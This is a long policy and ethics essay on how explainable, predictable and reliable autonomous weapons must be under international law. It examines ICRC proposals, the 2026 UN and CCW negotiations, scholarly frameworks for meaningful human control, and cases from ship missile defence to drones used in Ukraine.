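In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban would cover how people use a weapon as well as how they design it, so the same munition could be lawful over open sea and prohibited over a town. Because all three verbs refer to the weapon's effects, an opaque network wouldn't automatically be banned, but a weapon with readable code would be if its users couldn't tell what it would hit. The hard case is a weapon like the sniffer dog, which its handler can predict but not explain. Whether the ban covers it depends on how much explanation is "sufficient", which the proposal doesn't settle.

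By August 2026 the ICRC was defending a draft that split the idea into two paragraphs. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC argued that together they implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. This legal claim is more ambitious than a request for a new rule, because a state can't decline an obligation it already has.

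The United States said it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but not with a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions already cover. So both sides accept that the law already restricts attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit, but they disagree about whether explainability is part of that restriction.

The ICRC also wanted to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, a limit included in earlier drafts. This would reduce how much anyone has to explain. A commander whose munition may attack only tanks still needs to know which objects it misidentifies as tanks, but not how it would detect that a bus has stopped carrying troops.

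The campaign group Article 36 focuses instead on the weapon's inner workings. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* treats explicability as a basic ethical principle. People should be able to understand how a technology works internally, which helps to hold someone accountable for its use. Civilian law has already adopted the principle, both as a requirement for systems and as part of what people can expect when automated data processing harms them. Under EU data protection law, for example, someone refused credit by an automated system can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

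According to Article 36, legally requiring autonomous weapons to be explicable would prohibit some of the ways they could function. It would also give national reviewers a basis for scrutinising weapons under development and make it easier to judge how people used the weapons that remained lawful.

The civilian comparison shows that the people a weapon harms need explanations too, as well as those who build, use or investigate it. If a munition destroys a farm lorry, the driver's family will want to know why it classified the lorry as a tank. The law of armed conflict gives them no clear right to that answer, and the army would probably plead secrecy. The comparison is limited because a strike, unlike a bank's decision on a loan, can't be reversed, so explanations before use matter more for weapons than for banking.

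A requirement about inner workings could also exclude a weapon that the ICRC's test about effects would allow. Suppose an opaque network has an excellent record in the place where an army wants to use it, and the only readable alternative hits three times as many lorries there. Requiring the readable model would then lead to more deaths.

### A minimum of each, then performance

Kwik and Van Engers's *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) argues that the law of armed conflict requires both performance and explainability, and that the two conflict in practice. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, a simpler model is easier to understand but has less predictive power, so the weapon makes more errors. The institute also notes that an opaque model makes it harder to hold users accountable, as Kwik and Van Engers had argued in 2021.

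Kwik and Van Engers derive four tenets from established principles, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. Under the resulting rule, a weapon has to meet legal minimums for both performance and explainability. Among the models that meet both, the state should put performance first.

In an invented example of such a rule, an army is choosing between four recognisers that find tanks equally well. It measures performance by how many lorries each would attack out of 1,000, and explainability by the share of test errors whose cause its engineers could find and confirm. To be accepted, a recogniser must attack no more than 5 lorries and have at least 60% of its errors explained.

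| Model | Lorries attacked per 1,000 | Errors explained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 12 | 95% | Rejected on performance |
| Small network | 4 | 80% | Meets both minimums |
| Medium network | 2 | 65% | Meets both minimums and performs better, so chosen |
| Large network | 1 | 20% | Rejected on explainability |

The army chooses the medium network, although the small one is easier to explain. This seems right, because once engineers understand a model well enough to find its main faults, understanding it slightly better matters less than identifying two more lorries correctly in every 1,000.

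Rejecting the large network is harder to defend, since it attacked the fewest lorries of all. The defence is that its figure holds only for conditions like the test. Suppose both larger networks rely on mud and would attack 50 lorries in 1,000 on wet ground. The engineers discover this about the medium network, and the army keeps it at base after rain. Nobody discovers it about the large one. If f is the share of lorries on wet ground, the expected number of lorries attacked per 1,000 on the road is

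large network: 1 × (1 − f) + 50 × f

medium network: 2 × (1 − f)

The two networks kill the same number of drivers when f = 1/51, or about 2%. If more than one lorry in fifty is on wet ground, the network with the better test result kills more drivers. The safer network also leaves enemy tanks alone in the rain, which some commanders would not accept.

The calculation also shows a problem with ranking performance above explainability. The ranking makes sense only if "performance" means performance where the army will use the weapon, and people often learn from explanations that the weapon will perform worse there than on the test range.

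Explainability and accuracy do not always conflict. Masking takes engineers time but does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. Training radar-image networks to ignore the background makes them easier to explain, and probably more accurate on new terrain as well. Kwik and Van Engers reasonably write only that improving explainability "may" reduce performance. A developer who assumes that the two always conflict may never look for a model that does well on both. Where such a model exists, the rule still works, because the army chooses that model.

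A more serious difficulty is that the law sets no percentage for the minimum, and Kwik and Van Engers offer only qualitative guidelines. In the invented case, the choice of network depends on the minimum being 60%. At 70%, the army would have to take the small network, and mistaken attacks would double. At 20%, it would take the large one. The measure is also debatable, because it covers what engineers can explain but not whether a commander could use any of it.

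Lawyers are used to applying standards that have no numerical threshold, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm. They can compare a commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have done, and they can draw on a long history of attacks. But they have hardly any comparable cases about how well people must understand a recogniser.

Australia suggested a better starting point in the UN debate. According to the transcript, it said that what matters is for a weapon to be sufficiently predictable and explainable "to inform the human judgment" and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. This still doesn't set a numerical threshold, but a reviewer can apply it by asking whether a commander has been told enough to decide whether to release the munition in a particular valley.

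### What armed forces require of themselves

Several armed forces have adopted something like explainability as policy. In 2021, NATO defence ministers agreed principles for the responsible use of AI. The one on explainability and traceability is that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The principles that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022 require that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible.

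The 2023 text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that the interface of an autonomous weapon be "readily understandable to trained operators". It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which say that personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Australia's defence science agency published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, which covers traceability but is advice rather than official policy.

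These documents differ in force, and none of them is international law. NATO's principles are political commitments that members carry out through their own rules. The American directive and the British principles apply inside the ministries that issued them, and those ministries can rewrite them. The American directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive its special senior review for urgent military need.

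They also don't specify how much explainability is required. "Appropriately" has the same weakness as the minimum without a value, and here the ministry that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The American rule that interfaces be readily understandable requires less than it may seem to, because a display could meet it while drawing a clear red box around a lorry and labelling it "tank".

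These policies show that governments can regard explainability as good practice without accepting that the law requires it. The United States requires understandable displays for its own weapons but denies that the law imposes a general duty to understand those weapons.

### How explainability left the UN text

The UN group's treatment of the four terms changed during 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported complaints in January that the draft omitted agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, in *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for the terms to be restored. By July the draft contained all four. In August the Chair suggested deleting "adequately" before "predictable" and requiring that a weapon's effects be predictable as well as its operation.

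Delegations objected to that paragraph for quite different reasons, as the United Nations transcripts of the last week show:

| State | Position on the four terms |
|---|---|
| Russia | Their meaning is unclear, and mentioning them without definitions is a problem; willing to help define them |
| United States | No general duty to understand a weapon exists, so the terms need a link to the rules on attacks |
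| Turkey | Absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems; restore "adequately" |
| United Arab Emirates | No agreed technical or legal definitions exist, so the terms shouldn't become absolute requirements |
| Britain | The terms lack distinct legal meaning but are in wide technical use; keep "explainable" and drop "traceable" |
| Australia | Acceptable with a qualifier such as "adequately" |
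| Pakistan, Mexico, Peru | Keep all four |

Britain dropped "traceable" because the word refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, which is close to explainability. The two overlap, but merging them would obscure a real difference. Someone with a complete log may still be unable to explain a strike, and an engineer can explain how a model treats mud without any record of who launched the munition.

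The day before adoption, the Chair circulated a revised draft that kept the terms and explained what they meant. He also changed the paragraph's opening so that states would ensure that a weapon "can be understood", rather than ensure an understanding of it. He told delegates that such an understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The United States had proposed the phrase "can be understood" earlier in the week.

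Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text the group adopted on 4 September no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it. The text still has an element about understanding. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair, presenting the report a week later, said its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

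The surviving requirement is limited to the weapon's use and effects, and doesn't cover the reasons for its decisions. The phrase "can be understood" also doesn't specify who must understand the use and effects, or require that anyone does. Under a literal reading, a state could comply by writing an accurate manual that no commander reads. The phrase "in different circumstances" is more useful, because an army that tested its munition only on dry grassland would struggle to argue that people can understand what it will do in mud.

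The elements are not legally binding. France reminded the group that the text is not a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript from the last evening, Turkey said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

States accepted the deletion of "explainable" for the sake of consensus and for very different reasons, so it is weak evidence of what they believe the law already requires. Russia wanted definitions, Turkey and Australia wanted a qualifier, and Britain wanted to keep the word. A government could now argue that states considered a duty of explainability and rejected it, but the debate gives that argument little support.

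### The November 2026 conference

The states party to the 1980 treaty met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. Many wanted a binding agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that regarded the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. That count dates from the morning of 4 September, so it covers support for drafts, not for the text that emerged that night. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure in its headline.

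The proposals differed mainly in speed. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

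The conference closed on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the call for a binding protocol, but the conference works by consensus among 128 states. The legal news service Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections.

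The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

Delegates can restore the four terms to the text only if no state refuses. Russia's offer to define the terms is worth taking up, even if it was partly a way to delay, because agreed definitions would also answer the Emirati objection and part of the British one. Until the end of 2028 at the earliest, any minimum of explainability will depend on how each state reads the older duties and on policies that its defence ministry can change.

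## How much uncertainty is permissible, and how that changes with the weapon and the setting

Neither law nor policy sets a minimum level of explainability, so someone still has to decide how much uncertainty a commander may accept when releasing a weapon. Lisa Miracchi Titus addressed this question in the 2021 Pennsylvania talk. The slides, *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), are credited to Miracchi, the name Titus used at the time.

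### What control cannot require

Titus argues that control over a weapon cannot require total information, infallibility, or the power to abort an attack at every moment. An archer has none of these but still controls the bow.

On Titus's account, control mostly requires knowledge. Titus points out that Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions all depend on what people know. This is less obvious for the condition about design, testing and training, because a working abort button gives its user power as well as knowledge. But if a munition cannot be recalled after launch, people can control it only through the decision to launch, which can only be as good as the knowledge behind it.

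Titus therefore proposes to define meaningful human control through permissible uncertainty. People would have to settle what a weapon's users may be uncertain about, and how uncertain. When the tank-hunting munition is used in the farming valley, the commander may reasonably not know which tank it will hit or at what minute, but must know whether it mistakes combine harvesters for tanks.

How much uncertainty is permissible also depends on a person's role, according to the abstract of Titus's 2022 talk in Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton's *Report on the ICRA’22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). For example, an operator needn't know how the developers chose their training pictures, nor a developer which valley the army will fight in. But gaps that are acceptable separately can together cause a disaster, as when only the commander knows about the harvest and only the developer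 knows that the recogniser has no category for harvesters. Someone must therefore be responsible for comparing what the two know.

The slides don't offer a test for when uncertainty becomes impermissible. A reasonable one would consider both whether the missing answer could change the decision and how hard it would be to get. If one day of testing would show whether the munition attacks harvesters, and the attack can wait a day, launching without testing is hard to defend. If nobody can find out in time, the commander has to plan as if the munition might attack harvesters, perhaps by keeping it away from the fields. This is close to the legal duty to take feasible precautions, so lawyers would find it familiar.

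### Fixing the level of autonomy instead

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would settle the matter by limiting what machines may do without a human. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who selects the target | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Human | Selects the target and starts the attack |
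| L2 | Human, from a list the program suggests | Chooses which target to attack |
| L3 | Program | Must approve the target before the attack |
| L4 | Program | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| L5 | Program | Nothing after defining the mission and activating the weapon |

Under the definition used here, only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous, because the others wait for a human before they strike.

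Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human involved for three reasons. A human can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians, a court can hold a human responsible, and decisions about life and death should belong to a moral agent. Their default is therefore L1 or L2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about the weapon's mission, where it is used, and how it works.

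In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L4 enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as missiles in a sufficiently structured environment. They would accept L3 when people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They would also accept L3 for attacks on people in places like deserts or the high seas, if no civilians are present, because the person approving the attack can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. They rule out L5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target.

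Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, since the missile can't loiter and would otherwise be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but wouldn't grant it an exception. An earlier Brimstone worked only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

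Titus prefers general criteria to a list of permitted levels, partly because criteria can outlast a particular generation of technology. A better reason is that a level of human control doesn't remove uncertainty. At L2, a human chooses from a list that the program drew up. Titus asks how such a program might favour certain errors or leave out legitimate targets, and compares this to racial bias in face recognition. If three of the five "tanks" on the operator's screen are lorries, the operator may kill a lorry driver despite having L2 control.

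On the other hand, when nobody knows enough, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default requires the state that wants more autonomy to make the case for it. Under Titus's criterion alone, an army could decide that its own ignorance was acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar complaint about the ICRC's proposals, which would ban two categories of weapon and constrain the rest, but wouldn't prohibit anything that states had failed to discuss.

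The weakness of their scheme is that the exceptions need international agreement. In November 2026, states couldn't agree even to start negotiating a binding treaty, so a detailed list of exceptions is presumably a long way off. A national weapons review could adopt the same default in the meantime, although Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a government can change its own policy later.

The two approaches differ less than they seem to. Mission, place and the weapon's workings are also the main sources of uncertainty about what it will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify their caution partly by how little anyone can know about its behaviour. A reviewer could start from L1 or L2 and allow more autonomy only when the remaining uncertainty is permissible for everyone involved.

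### Choosing by description

A commander can order an attack on the tank at the crossroads, or on any tank that comes down this road tonight. Philosophers call a choice of one particular thing *de re*, and a choice of whatever fits a description *de dicto*. A shop that promises a prize to its thousandth customer has chosen the winner *de dicto*, without knowing who it will be.

Titus explains that people who don't select each target themselves can choose targets only by description. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes the same point in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 selected "a target category, not a victim".

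How much this matters depends on how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. If an operator sees three tanks in a field and fires three missiles that automatically allocate the tanks between them, Amoroso and Tamburrini count that as L1, because the operator has chosen those tanks. Searching the same field for "any tank" over the next thirty seconds would be nearly the same choice, but searching the whole valley over the next six hours would not, because the operator can't know what will drive into it.

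A commander who chooses targets by description also relies on a second description, the machine's. The commander means "enemy tank", but the machine attacks anything that scores 0.80 or more. False engagements happen when an object fits the machine's description but not the commander's. Someone who picks out one tank through a gunsight causes a false engagement only if they are wrong about that object, whereas someone who releases an autonomous munition needs to know, at least roughly, what else fits the machine's description. Explaining how well the two descriptions match therefore matters more when a human sees less of the particular target.

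### Whether people become data

Many people object that autonomous weapons reduce their victims to data, and better testing wouldn't remove that objection. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Titus quotes, wrote in 2019 that the victim is "reduced to a data point in an automated killing machinery". An ICRC expert has similarly complained that weapons targeting people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

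Titus replies that these weapons are tools, not agents. As with an arrow, the people who release a drone decide that somebody should die, and the useful question is whether their decision was properly constrained. Titus would also like people to stop talking about "killer robots", since the phrase draws attention away from the people who make that decision.

This answers the worry that a machine has passed judgement on a human being. It is less effective against the objection, which Amoroso and Tamburrini take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that nobody has decided whether this person should live or die. The philosopher Susanne Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a robot following its algorithm, just as there is nothing inconsiderate in a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that checking whether someone is a legitimate target is different from weighing the value of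 that person's life.

But armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gun crew shelling a trench doesn't know who is in it. If killing someone without considering them individually is always an affront, then so is most artillery fire, and few critics of autonomous weapons want to say that.

The shell still differs from the drone because nobody on the gun crew can see into the trench, whereas the drone's camera may have a clear picture of a soldier with raised hands. If a working video link would let an operator look at that picture, not looking is a choice, and the uncertainty is hard to call permissible. If jamming has cut the link, the operator's position is closer to the gun crew's. The dignity objection seems strongest where a human could easily have looked but the army set up the operation so that nobody did.

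Titus also expects societies to differ over which uncertainties they will tolerate, and draws on the philosopher Serene Khader's *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019). Khader argues that feminists everywhere must oppose sexist oppression but needn't all adopt Western values and strategies, such as secularism. By analogy, every society would have to eliminate impermissible uncertainty about its weapons, but wouldn't have to accept a Western list of what is impermissible. Some might insist that a human look at every person before an attack, while others might accept a description if the area is small enough. Titus hopes that states could then work towards standards acceptable to all.

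The analogy is incomplete because the society that tolerates the uncertainty is often not the one that suffers from it. *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026), written from experience in the Global South, warns that the people who will suffer most from automated force are those who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them. The claim about variation therefore works best above a common legal minimum. Societies can differ over whether to demand more than the law does, but all must accept its ban on attacking civilians.

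### The Red Cross case against targeting people

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and much of its case rests on law rather than dignity. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also in danger, because a person's status can change rapidly before a strike (ICRC, 2026). A weapon that can't recognise surrender may in effect give no quarter, or leave no survivors, which the law forbids.

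The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread. Police forces could acquire them for use outside armed conflict, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals could modify them. The ICRC therefore proposed in August 2026 that states ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that otherwise use a target profile representing people. The wording would cover a munition that reacts to a human shape and a mine that reacts to a footstep. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) repeated the call for such a ban.

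The organisation's representative, Gisel, told reporters that the worst categories are weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the operators can't adequately predict (Al-Monitor, 2026). The organisation isn't asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

Titus's framework has room for this ban. Nobody can know before launch whether the person in front of the sensor will be surrendering, and if the machine can't detect it either, the uncertainty remains. Under a ban, that uncertainty is impermissible everywhere. Titus would prefer to decide case by case whether it is permissible, but if the answer would nearly always be no, a simple ban is easier to follow and enforce. The argument for case-by-case judgement would be stronger if engineers could show that a machine reliably recognised surrender in realistic conditions, including when the enemy fakes it.

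### Reliable for whom, and where

Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon can sensibly be called reliable or unreliable only for a certain task and a certain user. Even a rifle has no single reliability figure, though its reliability can be defined simply as how seldom it jams. It may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech will also have fewer failures than a novice with the same rifle.

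Wood expects that replacing one rifleman with an autonomous robot would take at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and that the robot's reliability would depend on all of them. A sandstorm can also make a weapon unreliable within an hour, even if the weapon performed well in tests.

Reliable behaviour can also be harmful. An anti-radiation missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source within its field of view, and usually can't tell a civilian source from a military one. If someone fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, it has behaved as it always does. Wood blames the user for this "misbehaviour", which is fair if someone had explained the missile's limits to the user beforehand.

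Wood goes slightly too far in concluding that claims about reliability can't support a blanket judgement against autonomous weapons. A critic can accept that reliability depends on the task and the user, and still argue that for one task, such as recognising surrender, no user in any realistic setting gets good enough results. This would be a blanket conclusion based on particular ones, and it is roughly what the ICRC claims.

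Wood's example of an acceptable case is an army sending an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, within a narrow area and time. Wood argues that this needs no more supervision than shelling the trench, since artillery crews don't make fresh judgements between shells either. But a machine that enters the trench may meet soldiers who have already put down their weapons, and the short time limit does little to protect them.

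### The features of a setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini report a useful definition of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about, and if it wouldn't happen without that order, in all relevantly similar situations. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. Seven features make uncertainty grow or shrink from one setting to another. They affect how justified the commander's confidence is, and therefore what somebody has to be able to explain.

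The type of target determines which facts matter. If the target is a warship, someone has to explain how the weapon distinguishes warships from ferries. If it is a person, they would have to explain how the weapon identifies a fighter and detects that the fighter has stopped fighting. How much harm a mistake can do depends on whether civilians are present. A weapon that confuses lorries with tanks needs little explanation if it is used on a range with no lorries.

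A weapon may encounter more things if it searches a larger area or searches for longer. A larger area includes more places that the commander must know about at launch, while a longer search gives those places more time to change, so information that was accurate at noon may be wrong by three o'clock.

A chance to intervene makes up for some ignorance if the operator has enough time and can see enough. Titus suggests asking which unforeseen events between release and impact are likely enough that a human must be able to step in. A bus could easily turn into the road during a five-minute flight, but is very unlikely to do so during a two-second one.

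Past experience with a weapon is less useful if the weapon keeps learning, because it may no longer behave as it did in testing. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require more human control even over weapons that finished learning before deployment, since their behaviour is harder to predict than that of weapons that follow fixed rules.

Enemy deception also makes test figures less reliable because an enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a recogniser's weak points. By deliberately altering inputs, researchers have made recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. An error that occurs in one of 10,000 ordinary pictures may occur every time after an enemy discovers what causes it. People who explain a weapon's weaknesses therefore also have to consider who else could learn of them.

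UNIDIR has collected 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air in Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026). Each comes with a detailed list of legal questions. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, the compendium deliberately gives no answers. The four cases below vary enough to suggest some:

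| Feature | Ship's missile defence | Radar-seeking munition | Armed robot at a checkpoint | Drones near Bakhmut, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Incoming missiles | Radar emitters | People and vehicles that seem to threaten | Anything in the area, by one account |
| Civilians | Few at sea, more near ports | Depends on where the radar is | Nearly everyone | Unknown |
| Area | Air close to the ship | Whole search zone | One stretch of road | Zone near the front line |
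| Duration | Seconds per attack | Up to nine hours for one model | Weeks or months | One mission |
| Chance to intervene | Brief | Little or none after launch | Good, if someone is watching | None |
| Learning | Usually none | Usually none | Probably a trained recogniser | AI on board, details unpublished |
| Deception | Decoys | False emitters, radars placed near civilians | Attackers who look like civilians | Unknown |

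### A ship's missile defence

Close-in defence systems such as the Phalanx are the easiest case. The ICRC says anti-missile systems on warships generally operate in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow them at L4, and Titus's slides group them among weapons with a low risk of harming people.

The captain needs to be able to explain which speeds and flight paths the gun treats as an attack, which friendly or civilian aircraft could look like one, and when to switch off the automatic mode. These answers may change when the ship enters a harbour beside an airport. The captain doesn't need an explanation of each shot, and would have no time to read one. Fairly large uncertainty is permissible about when the gun will fire, but very little about whether it will fire at a helicopter.

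A reviewer has to explain how the gun distinguishes missiles from crewed aircraft. Classifying it as a weapon that attacks only objects isn't enough, because that describes its intended targets and not its mistakes. The Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew was also there to shoot down missiles.

### A radar-seeking munition

People can read the rule a radar-seeking munition uses to match targets and still know too little about the surroundings of the radar it will strike. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can search for up to nine hours, and Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that an enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital during that time.

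Suppose a radar crew needs ten minutes to pack up and then drives at 30 kilometres an hour to a village ten kilometres away. The radar could be in the village half an hour after the commander last saw it in an empty field. Without fresh information, the commander can vouch for the radar's surroundings for only that half hour, but the munition may keep searching for another eight and a half hours.

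The commander must therefore be able to explain why, until the search ends, any radar the munition might find would still be a lawful target in acceptable surroundings. Over open sea, that may be possible for the whole nine hours. Near the village, the search would have to be much shorter, or the commander would need a way to call off the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would count the loitering as a reason for L1 or L2 everywhere, which seems stricter than necessary for a short search over water.

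The reviewer has to explain how distinct the signals in the library are from civilian radar signals, such as those from airports, and what the munition does if the target radar switches off during the dive. The reviewer should also ask how the munition would respond to a false emitter. If an enemy can use a cheap transmitter to draw the munition onto a house, commanders need to know that before they use the munition near houses.

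### An armed robot at a checkpoint

Nearly everyone at a checkpoint is a civilian, and the few attackers try to look like civilians, so even a low error rate is alarming. Suppose 500 vehicles pass each day, with one attacker every 100 days. If the robot identifies every attacker and mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for an attacker's, over 100 days it would flag one attacker and about 50 innocent drivers.

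Knowing which features trigger the robot wouldn't solve this. A car that fails to stop may have bad brakes, or a driver who is frightened or can't read the sign. The robot might perfectly identify every "vehicle that ignores two warnings", but that description doesn't pick out attackers well enough.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept L3 for South Korea's robotic sentries on its border with the North because the demilitarised zone is a structured environment without civilians. For similar sentries at an ordinary checkpoint, their default of L1 or L2 would apply.

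The robot also changes which uncertainties are permissible. A soldier who sees a car speeding towards the barrier may have to fire without being sure, because waiting could be fatal, but a robot can wait. According to Koditschek and colleagues, Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued at the 2022 workshop that autonomous machines can take much greater risks to get much better information. If the robot can drive up to the car and look inside, its users can't excuse a mistake by pointing to the uncertainty a soldier would have faced. The robot loses this advantage if soldiers or a queue of other cars are right behind it.

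The operator must be able to explain what makes the robot treat someone as a threat, which innocent behaviour looks the same, and what makes it stand down. This is the only one of the four weapons that must also be explained to the people facing it. Drivers need signs they can read that tell them what triggers the robot, because otherwise they can't avoid triggering it.

The reviewer has to establish which law applies, since much of the work at a checkpoint is closer to policing than to combat. Under human rights law, the reviewer would have to explain why force is absolutely necessary in each situation where the robot may use it. That seems out of reach at present for lethal force without a human decision. A robot that only inspects cars and alerts a soldier would be much easier to justify.

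### The drones in Ukraine

In June 2026, news spread that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) traces the story to a single interview that *New Scientist* published on 10 June. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy.

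Kokhanovskyy said the Ukrainians had sent ten quadcopters to the front line in an autonomous "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human-piloted drones later surveyed the area, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

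This is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that Kokhanovskyy's current company took no part in the test, though he said he had first-hand information about it. He also sells drones, and officials at the event said the government was discussing whether to relax Ukraine's ban on letting drones choose human targets by themselves. The account could still be true, and a one-off test of this kind was technically quite possible in 2024, but it establishes little about how the drones chose their targets. Ten drones flew and the survey found two soldiers and a truck, so several drones may have missed, failed, or hit something that nobody recorded.

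Other evidence suggests that such weapons are in use. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found no parts for communicating with an operator, but enough computing power to run recognition software. Observers have also seen these drones select targets independently.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the Ukrainian drones were easy to explain because they attacked everything they saw. A commander could predict their behaviour without knowing anything about neural networks. But because the drones had no rule for sparing anyone, the uncertainty would be unacceptable in most places, and whether they could be used would depend on the area. The commander would have to explain how they knew that no civilians were there, how the drones would stay inside the boundary without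 a link, and what would happen to a soldier who was wounded or tried to surrender. The last question has no good answer for a weapon that attacks everything, so a reviewer should reject the weapon for any place where people might be out of the fight.

"Everything" may also have been a salesman's exaggeration. If the drones used a recogniser trained on soldiers and vehicles, the reviewer would need to know what it had learned to treat as a soldier, and how it responded to farmers, medics and bodies. The published accounts don't settle this, and without video or recorded sensor data, the people who launched the drones might not be able to either.

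Investigators had more evidence after the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), *The New York Times* relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. These sources belong to one side in the war, but they had physical evidence. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable.

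According to The Insider, operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and on the last stretch it selected its own target using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing three civilians. The recognition software may therefore have worked as its developers intended. Explaining why it identified something as a propane tank would do little to help investigators understand why these people died.

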